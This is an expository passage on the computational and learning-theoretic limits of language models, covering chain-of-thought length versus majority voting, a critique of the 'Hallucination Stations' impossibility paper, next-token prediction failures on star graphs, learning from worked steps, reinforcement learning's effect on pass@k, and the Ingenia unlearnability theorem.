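A system can also divide its tokens among many short chains and take a majority vote on the answer, which saves time because the chains can run at once. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with using one long chain. The task was to decide which of two target points in a graph with two separate pieces was in the same piece as the starting point, so a random guess would be right half the time.

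One chain of polynomial length can solve this problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing, provided that TC0 does not contain L. Each short chain fits in a TC0 circuit, and the vote adds only one threshold gate, so the combined circuit is still in TC0.

This theorem does not show an exponential gap, and it covers only chains of fixed length. A sharper result comes from a simplified model in which a chain can explore the network only by listing the neighbours of points it has already found. The network is a row of *d* junctions, with a short route and one twice as long between each junction and the next. The two routes look alike at the junction, and choosing at random gives a journey about one and a half times as long as the shortest one. A chain whose budget is a fixed percentage below that average succeeds only if it picks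 the short route unusually often, and the chance of that falls exponentially with *d*. The number of such chains needed for a reliable vote therefore grows exponentially. A single chain with a budget of slightly more than twice the shortest distance almost always succeeds on long rows.

Nobody has proved that this model describes transformers, but small ones behaved much as it predicts. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer networks on similar graphs with dead ends added. At the greatest depth, five, a network trained to write only the shortest path scored 0.0%, in line with the 1-in-768 chance of guessing every branch correctly. A network trained to write out the whole search, including its wrong turns, scored 100%.

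Three open language models with 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, and they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Once the chains were long enough, making them longer helped less and less, and it became better to spend tokens on more votes. These experiments cover only one kind of problem, and the best balance between length and votes may differ for other kinds.

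### Are some problems inherently serial?

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and planning, requires more steps in sequence, and that more parallel computation will not be enough. Sudoku is one of its examples. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra helpers are of little use.

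Their definition counts a problem as parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log *n*. Any other problem is inherently serial. This allows much more depth than TC0 does. The cup game and path-finding count as parallel because the doubling methods solve them within this depth. Circuit evaluation is inherently serial if any problem in P is. Most researchers believe that some are, but nobody has proved it.

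Liu and colleagues propose several practical examples, and the evidence for them varies. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that update by a rule based on their neighbours' values. One such rule, with only eight cases, can carry out any computation, and predicting the state of many automata is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate any computer, so predicting their exact movements is equally hard in general.

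The argument is weaker for mathematical questions. A school word problem resembles circuit evaluation because its quantities are calculated from one another. But a special case of a hard problem can be easy, as multiplication is, and a typical word problem has only a handful of quantities. Better evidence comes from experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which longer chains beat majority votes with the same total number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks.

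Running a network many times does not always provide the missing steps. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and run a network repeatedly to remove it. If the network is in TC0 and has learned its task well, and the complexity of the output does not grow with the input, the model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many rounds. This is because the rounds converge so quickly that a fixed number of them comes close to the final result.

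The hypothesis has limits that its proponents acknowledge. It concerns the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most inputs that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. For problems outside P, the total amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in sequence. The hypothesis also doesn't count against a transformer that writes a chain of thought, which Liu and colleagues list among the methods that can solve serial problems.

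### From possible chains to working ones

The positive theorems rely on weights constructed by hand, so they leave open whether training would find those weights. The junction experiments provide some encouraging evidence. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a network that had learned to write a path without its wrong turns and trained it further on its own successful chains. After four rounds, its score on graphs of depth three rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains became longer. But this was a small network trained for one task.

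The constructions also assume that every token is correct. In the cup game, one wrong arrangement usually makes all the later ones wrong, so a reliable long chain needs either a very low error rate or some way to catch and correct mistakes.

Finally, the whole chain has to fit in the context window. A window of 256,000 tokens fits about 128,000 swaps in the cup game and the same number of written arrangements. If a search writes *n*² tokens for an input of *n* tokens, the input can be only about 500 tokens long. With a fixed window and no other storage, a model can't run every algorithm on inputs of every size. Physical computers have the same limitation, but an ordinary laptop can store billions of symbols, and a language model needs external memory to match that.

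## Does the 2025 proof that AI agents must fail hold up?

A model that can write enough tokens can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation. Sikka and Sikka (2025) contradicted this in *Hallucination Stations*, a widely reported paper from July. They argued that language models cannot carry out tasks above a fairly low level of complexity, or check whether anyone else has carried them out correctly. They applied the same conclusion to agents, which are systems that use a language model to act with little supervision, for example to book travel or file taxes.

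### The argument

The paper starts with how much computation attention requires. For a prompt of *N* tokens and vectors of *d* numbers, attention makes about *N*² comparisons, and each takes about *d* multiplications. The Sikkas therefore estimate that running the model takes about *N*²·*d* operations, whatever the prompt asks for. On their computer, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, whether it was asked to explain renewable energy or solve a number puzzle.

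They concluded that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than *N*²·*d* steps, because nobody can complete a task in fewer steps than it requires. Their Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of length *N* that contains a task of size *n* < *N* and complexity "O(*n*³) or higher". Given such a prompt, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The proof is a short appeal to the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem guarantees that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in a smaller amount. A corollary applies the same reasoning to checking answers. Some answers take more than *N*²·*d* steps to verify, so a second model can't be relied on to catch the first one's mistakes.

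The paper attracted little notice until Wired featured it in January 2026. Varin Sikka was at Stanford, and his father and co-author, Vishal Sikka, is a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. "There is no way they can be reliable," Vishal Sikka told Wired. Futurism quoted the interview and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. That January, the paper's listing still described it as "to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews", referring to a large AI conference. The Polish site Geekweek was less cautious than Futurism, titling its article *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność* ("AI will hit a wall. They have proved that it cannot grow forever"). *The ceiling problem*, an opinion column in Financial Express, took the paper to describe a ceiling that engineering can raise but not remove.

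### The cost of a token and the cost of an answer

*N*²·*d* estimates the computation in one pass, which produces one token, but Theorem 1 is about the whole response. The paper mentions that each token takes its own calculation of this size but never adds the calculations up. A commenter called hwayne made this objection on a programming forum, under yonkeltron's post *Hallucination Stations*. He or she compared the paper's argument to claiming that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

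As with any chain of thought, the work of attention grows with the square of the whole text's length, so writing *T* tokens after a prompt of *N* tokens takes about (*N* + *T*)²·*d* operations. For a prompt of 17 tokens and a short answer of 1,000, that is about 3,600 times the paper's limit. The length of the prompt does not determine *T*. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats the computation a model spends on reasoning as proportional to the number of reasoning tokens it generates.

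The formula doesn't fit the paper's own measurement either. Since 17² is 289, *N*²·*d* comes to 109 billion only if *d* is about 378 million, but the vectors in models like this one have a few thousand numbers. A better estimate is one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Meta's *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct AWQ*, a page describing the model, lists 3.21 billion weights. For 17 tokens, that makes 109.1 billion operations, within about 0.1% of the measured figure.

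On short prompts, nearly all the computation consists of multiplying each token's vector by the network's weights, and this grows in proportion to *N*. The interactive guide *tensor shapes* attributes about 65% of operations in a typical case to the feed-forward layers alone. The Sikkas gave a fuller formula, *N*²·*d* + *N*·*d*², but dropped the second term because modern prompts can be much longer than *d*. That is reasonable for a million-token prompt but badly wrong for a 17-token one. The mistake doesn't invalidate the proof, because *d* is constant for any given model and the number of operations in a pass still grows no faster than *N*². But the threshold, which the paper suggests one can think of as a bound on a model's "intelligence", is far from the actual number of operations in a pass on ordinary prompts.

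### What follows from the time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem concerns yes-or-no problems and applies to any two time limits where the larger exceeds the smaller by more than a logarithmic factor. Its proof constructs a problem that can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller.

A program, here called Contrary, takes the text of another program, runs that program on that same text for as long as the smaller limit allows, and then gives the opposite answer. If some program always finished within the smaller limit and always gave the same answer as Contrary, then given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Contrary needs somewhat more time than the smaller limit, because running another program step by step adds overhead.

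A correct theorem about transformers does follow. For any transformer that answers yes or no in a single pass, there is a problem solvable in *n*³ steps that it gets wrong on some inputs, because an ordinary computer can simulate the pass in roughly *N*² steps. This result is weak compared with the TC0 bound, which (if TC0 and NC1 differ) already rules out solving the cup game in one pass, even though the game takes only *n* steps.

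According to Theorem 1, the model fails on every task of cubic complexity or higher, but the hierarchy theorem does not support that. Contrary is an artificial problem, and its existence does not show that any familiar task needs *n*³ steps. Matrix multiplication is one of the paper's main examples, and the usual method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. But Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about *n*^2.81, later methods have brought the exponent below 2.38, and nobody has proved that the task needs much more than *n*². The running time of a known method is only an upper limit on the number of steps a task needs.

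Some natural problems provably require enormous amounts of computation. The paper mentions one, reachability in Petri nets, which is the problem of deciding whether a system of counters can get from one state to another under given rules. No computer of any kind can solve every case of this problem quickly, so the limit isn't specific to language models.

A program that runs for too little time to solve every case of a problem may still be right on nearly every input that occurs in practice. The Sikkas deal with this by defining hallucination to include correct answers if the model did not carry out the task properly. Under that definition, a model that spots a valid shortcut might be hallucinating. A model that cannot complete a task can also say that the task is too long instead of inventing an answer.

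### The examples, with numbers

Matrix multiplication fails as an example even if it really takes *n*³ steps. To multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, the model needs all 2*n*² entries in the prompt. So *N* is at least 2*n*², and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is always more than *n*³. For two 100-by-100 matrices, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. *N*² is then at least 400 million, before multiplying by *d*, while the task takes one million multiplications. The task satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 but needs much less than the amount of computation that the theorem assumes the model can do.

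The paper adds that the model will fail when the matrices' dimensions exceed its vocabulary size, but doesn't explain why vocabulary size matters. For a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each matrix would have about 17 billion entries, too many to fit in any current model's context window.

Another of the paper's examples, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, has the same problem. The Floyd–Warshall method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points, but a full table of distances already puts *n*² numbers in the prompt. If the network has few links, the prompt can be much shorter, but faster methods also exist for such networks.

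The example of listing strings is better. The prompt "list every string of *k* tokens" is short, and with two tokens to choose from there are 2^*k* strings. A window of 256,000 tokens has room for all 16,384 strings of length 14, which take up about 229,000 tokens, but not for all the strings of length 15. The length of the answer stops the model, as it would stop a person with a limited supply of paper. The paper wrongly claims that counting the strings is impossible for the same reason. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of length 20, and working that out takes five multiplications.

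One example in the paper is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The Sikkas wrote that verifying that a claimed route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. The exact number of routes is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. They ruled out precomputed bounds, heuristics and approximations, but an exact method that uses none of these, and doesn't compare every route, has been known since 1962.

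The Held–Karp method, named after Michael Held and Richard Karp, avoids comparing whole routes. Suppose a route starts at home, visits Bern, Lyon and Milan in some order, and then continues from Milan. There are two ways to begin, home–Bern–Lyon–Milan and home–Lyon–Bern–Milan. The rest of the trip is the same after either, so the longer one can never be part of the shortest route. The method therefore keeps only one number for each set *S* of visited cities and each last city *j*, the length *C*(*S*, *j*) of the shortest way to visit them all and end at *j*. It builds these numbers up from smaller sets:

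*C*(*S*, *j*) = the smallest value of *C*(*S* without *j*, *i*) + distance(*i*, *j*), over all other cities *i* in *S*.

There are at most *n*·2ⁿ such numbers, and each takes at most *n* comparisons, so the total is about *n*²·2ⁿ. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, roughly 145 million times fewer than the number of routes, and a laptop can do them in seconds.

The number of steps still grows exponentially, and for 60 cities the same formula gives about 4 × 10²¹. So the paper is right that exact answers to large routing problems can take a great deal of computation, but its figure for 20 cities comes from an inefficient method.

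### Can one agent check another's work?

In the paper's argument about checking, one agent solves a task that takes *n*³ steps or more, and a second agent verifies the solution. The argument assumes that verification must in general take at least as long as the task. As hwayne pointed out, this confuses the time needed to find a solution with the time needed to check it. Checking can be far quicker, as it appears to be for many problems in NP.

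Matrix multiplication is a counterexample from the paper. To check whether *A* times *B* equals *C*, one can pick a list *r* of random zeros and ones, multiply *B* by *r*, multiply *A* by the result, and compare this with *C* times *r*. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that if *C* is wrong, each test detects it with probability at least one half. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of computing the product takes a billion multiplications. Twenty tests take 60 million and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all missing an error.

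Easy checks make an unreliable system much more useful. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, observes that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can tell which 10% of its answers are wrong. He also recommends simple consistency checks, such as whether the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs. These checks catch some errors but can't establish that an answer is correct.

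Other answers are hard to check, and the Sikkas have a point about these. Adding up the distances shows that a route is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can confirm in all cases that a route is the shortest. The Sikkas also mention model checking, which verifies a hardware or software design by examining the states it can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. An agent, like anyone else, may therefore have no practical way to be certain that a schedule is optimal or that a large program has no faults.

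### Reasoning models and token budgets

The Sikkas gave two reasons to doubt that models can get past the limit by writing a long chain of thought. One is that each token still comes from the same basic operation, and a single step of the reasoning may need more computation than that operation provides. But a model can divide a hard step into easier ones. In the Turing machine construction, each token records one step of an ordinary algorithm, and the model can compute that step in a single pass.

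Their other reason is that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is correct and is the strongest part of the paper. A system that can write only *T* tokens gets only *T* passes, which limits its total work, and some tasks require more. If a model wrote one token for each step of the Held–Karp method, a 20-city problem would fill a 256,000-token window about 1,600 times. The Sikkas also cite Apple's experiments, in which reasoning models failed on larger puzzles.

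This ceiling depends on the token budget, not on *N*²·*d*, and developers can raise it. A task's token use also depends on more than its running time on an ordinary computer. *LLM Complexity* (2026) ranks problems by their complexity for language models and fits the ranking with a weighted mixture of output length, memory use and running time. The weights vary between models.

Near the end of the paper, the Sikkas limit their conclusion to individual models and write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This concession is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, which covers agents as well as models. It also undermines the claim about reasoning. If two copies of a model can exceed the limit by exchanging messages, a single copy can do the same by writing both sides of the exchange and reading them back, as long as the text fits in its context window.

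Vishal Sikka went further in his interview with Wired, saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Most agents in use already have such components, including program interpreters that could run Held–Karp directly. The paper's advice to take extreme care where accuracy matters is still sensible, but it has to rest on how often such systems make mistakes in practice.

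## Does training on prediction limit what a model learns?

The Sikkas' argument concerned how much computation a model can do. Another common argument would apply even to a network with unlimited computation. Training rewards the network only for matching text that people wrote, so, according to this argument, it will at best learn to write as well as they did.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

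Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, replied to this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the line only had to multiply 89 by 97 and put the result first. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

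Ordinary text contains milder versions of this. The results section of a scientific paper reports something the researchers did not know before they ran the experiment. Mistakes can also take skill to predict. A pupil who forgets to carry may write 27 + 48 = 65, and a model has to do the sum and allow for the pupil's habit to predict this reliably.

The training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In base 2, a model that gives the correct factor of a number a probability of 1/16 has a penalty of 4, and a model that is certain of it has a penalty of 0. Better prediction lowers the penalty even if the text's author could not have predicted as well, so the objective does not limit the model to human-level prediction.

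Training may not produce every ability that the objective rewards. Yudkowsky says that these models will not factor large numbers, and several commenters on his post distinguished what the objective rewards from what a particular network can achieve. Lists of factored numbers are also a tiny share of the internet, so failing to predict them barely raises a model's average loss.

The imitation argument is closer to the truth about what a model writes by default. A model that predicts the careless pupil perfectly will also write 65 when it continues the pupil's homework, even if it could do the sum correctly. Its output then understates its ability, and a different prompt or further training may bring out the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor confuses levels. The label fits people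 in the same sense, because their brains predict what their senses will register next.

### A simple task that ordinary training fails to teach

Training on prediction can teach a model the wrong thing even when the objective sets no upper limit on what the model could learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple path-finding task on which this happens. They distinguish between using a model and training it. In use, the model receives the tokens it has already generated as input. In training, it receives the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have generated, a practice called teacher forcing.

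Their task uses a star graph, in which several separate arms lead away from a central point. For example, a graph with two arms might be 7 → 12 → 31 → 5 and 7 → 40 → 23 → 18. The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 18. The correct answer is 7, 40, 23, 18. It is easy to find by working backwards from 18 to 23, then 40, then 7, because only one link leads into each point.

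Teacher forcing turns the answer into a separate prediction problem for each token:

| Token to predict | Correct answer so far | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | Trace the path back from 18 |
| 23 | 7, 40 | Look up the link that starts at 40 |
| 18 | 7, 40, 23 | Look up the link that starts at 23 |

Only the choice of 40 requires planning. The model can predict the later tokens by following links from the point it has just read, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

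Once a network has learned the shortcut, training on the later tokens no longer teaches it to trace paths backwards. It can then learn to do so only from training on the first choice, where partial progress doesn't improve its predictions. If tracing back takes five lookups, a network that gets four right still ends up at an arbitrary point. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with path length, but they acknowledge that their overall argument is empirical and conceptual, not a formal proof.

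The researchers trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a state-space model. On graphs with two, five and ten arms, all three fitted the training data but did only about as well on new graphs as picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. So the models had learned the shortcut of following a given arm, but nothing about which arm to choose.

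Two changes to the training repaired much of the damage. One was to have the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. The other, "teacherless" training, replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model had to work out every point from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large gave these results:

| Arms | Points per path | Random choice | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed path |
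|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

During teacherless training, accuracy rose first on the later points of the path, which suggests that the network learned the backward method on its own. But this training was often too hard. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graphs, and Mamba failed on every graph.

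A model trained on reversed paths still predicts one token at a time with teacher forcing. The failure therefore comes from combining this training with answers whose first token depends on work the model has not written out. A model that learned to write the backward path as a chain of thought before the answer would not need to guess.

Later researchers have looked for more reliable fixes. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that small transformers trained to predict several tokens at once still failed on graphs with five arms of five points, but those trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test graph. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph size tested, using a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state. In *Thinking into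 the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues let a network run several internal steps before it chooses a token, and train those steps to match the tokens that follow. On mazes and Sudoku, this did much better than ordinary training.

It is unclear how far the failure extends beyond such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they note that a model that has already learned path-finding from worked examples might solve the task. They also don't know whether the problem affects ordinary text. There is some evidence that prediction alone can teach a model to look ahead. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites studies that found internal patterns representing concepts several tokens long. The star graph shows that even extensive next-token training can fail to teach an easy task, but it leaves open whether such training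 can teach planning in other cases.

### What worked steps make learnable

Simple predictors can learn much more when the data include the intermediate work. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset of this kind from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier ones, like a single threshold unit.

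A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but a linear predictor can if it writes the values of OR and AND before the answer and uses a separate set of weights for each token. It can imitate any circuit of threshold gates in the same way, by writing one token per gate. Any program that runs in polynomial time corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, so the predictor needs only a polynomial number of tokens to imitate it.

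This also makes learning easier, because every intermediate token in the training data is a correct answer to a small problem, and simple methods can learn linear rules efficiently. But the learner has to get each rule very nearly right. Keeping the error at each step below 0.001% is enough to keep the total error below 1% over 1,000 steps.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) had already shown in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* how much the steps can matter, using a harder version of parity. Someone secretly chooses half the positions in a string of bits, and the learner has to predict whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If the secret positions in an eight-bit string are 1, 3, 6 and 8, the input 10110100 has the bits 1, 1, 1 and 0 there, so the answer is "odd".

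Learning this from inputs and answers alone is very hard, because a learner with even one position wrong predicts the answers for random strings correctly exactly half the time, no better than if it had guessed the positions at random. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works by following small improvements, and here there are almost none. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 positions.

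Worked steps break the problem into parts that each depend on only two earlier tokens. In the example, the training text would first give the parity of bits 1 and 3, which is even, then that of bits 6 and 8, which is odd, and then combine the two. For the first step on a 32-bit string, the learner has only 496 pairs to consider.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the parity task in a polynomial number of training updates when the text includes the intermediate steps, while ordinary gradient descent without the steps needs exponentially many. The lower bound does not cover every variant of gradient descent, since some special starting weights make parities learnable. In their experiments, a transformer trained without the steps failed to learn the 32-bit task after more than two million updates, but learned it easily when trained with them.

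The result extends to every problem in P. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these problems from inputs and answers alone, but a network can learn them from worked steps. This matters for impossibility proofs such as the Ingenia theorem, which concern learning from examples of behaviour.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the star-graph failure is consistent with these theorems. The reversed path is the worked solution, and it never appears before the first choice in the standard training data.

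The theorems require someone to supply the right steps. Malach's dataset comes from running a program that already computes the function, so he shows that a predictor can learn any known method, not that it can discover one. He also found that combining *k* bits at each step, instead of two, shortens a parity chain but can make the learning time grow exponentially with *k*.

The internet contains many worked examples, but much human thinking never gets written down. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, and a novelist may settle the ending before writing the first chapter. A model trained on such text has to find the missing steps some other way. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained only on finished stories would write arbitrary plot twists, although they have not tested this.

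### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

Reinforcement learning is now the main way developers try to make models find useful steps. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a checker marks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of the successful solutions more likely. The reward does not depend on whether a person would have written the solution, so this objective does not limit the model to human ability either. But the model has to produce a successful solution before training can reinforce it.

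In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability. They compared models before and after this training using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

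An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems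 it had solved on an easier test, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models. Their coverage results support this well, since the original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. A further test, which measured the probability the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions, used only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@*k* curve. That fits the theorems about worked steps, because the stronger model supplies those steps.

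Whether a model is limited by what was "already present" before training depends on how many attempts one allows. As Yue and colleagues note, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Suppose a proof requires 40 correct choices, and a model makes each one correctly half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate at each choice to 99%, the model will complete it about two thirds of the time. One could call this selecting from what the original model might have written, but in practice nobody could have obtained the proof from that model. The model could reach the higher success rate gradually by training on shorter proofs first.

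Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia replied with ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer, and argued that prolonged training does produce new solutions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then counted gains and losses separately. They found that, within the numbers of attempts they tested, models solved some new problems after reinforcement learning but failed on a larger number that they had solved before.

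The best evidence from 2026 helps explain both findings. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested, throughout training, problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training continued, so the overall score did not show the gains. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and would then have a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training.

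A second experiment in the same paper is less open to that objection. Restricting the training updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed raised overall pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks. Updates from problems the model already solved more often could lower it. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, and choosing problems better can avoid it.

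*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families. Its method identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides teacher guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Because the teacher supplies part of the solution, these gains are weaker evidence that a model can discover new methods alone.

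These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and that it can add some new ones if training concentrates on problems the model does not yet solve. They don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. Yue and colleagues point out that it produced superhuman play in Go, and suggest that language models may gain less because they explore too little of the vast space of possible texts, or because their training rarely lets them act, observe the result and try again.

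## Can human-level AI be proved unlearnable, or errors proved unavoidable?

Experiments on today's training methods cannot rule out a better one, but a theorem about learning could, because it would cover every method. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that no feasible procedure can learn to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour. Other researchers have offered proofs that every language model must sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

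### The Ingenia theorem

The first claim comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). Its theorem is named after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of human behaviour from a distribution *D* and use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

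Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person did in it. Out of a finite set *B* of possible behaviours, the subset *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that picks human-like behaviours slightly more often than a random choice would:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

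The margin *ε*(*n*) can be as small as 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, so with *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 1 a program only has to succeed 1.1% of the time. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast as *n* grows. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they grant that a suitable program exists.

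To show that finding the program is hard, they start from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Its examples pair a string *x* of *n* bits with a single bit *y*, and they come with a guarantee that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* perfectly
- no program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

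The task is to say which case holds. In the second case, even the best short program does almost no better than a coin toss. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, its advantage is at most 2^(−100). The two cases are very different, but telling them apart is hard because a short program can produce data that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. One can give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, and test the program it returns on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists and this process is repeated enough times, the best program returned will very probably beat 50% by a noticeable margin. If no perfect program exists, no program the method returns can beat 50% by that margin. A margin of one percentage point is easy to detect, since a score on 100,000 fresh examples typically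 varies by only about 0.16 points. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result under the standard assumption that fast methods, even those that use random choices, cannot solve every problem in NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of single capacities such as language and perception. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could quickly learn the parts and put them together would have a fast method for the whole.

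### Does the proof concern human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof uses *D* for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, *D* is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The reduction therefore needs a method that can learn from any distribution. A method might learn how people answer greetings but be unable to predict the output of a cipher with a secret key, and it would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

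Guerzhoy (2026) writes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the proof does establish that some efficiently computable functions are not learnable, under standard assumptions. Researchers have known this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess, so a learner can rule out nearly all conceivable distributions before seeing any data.

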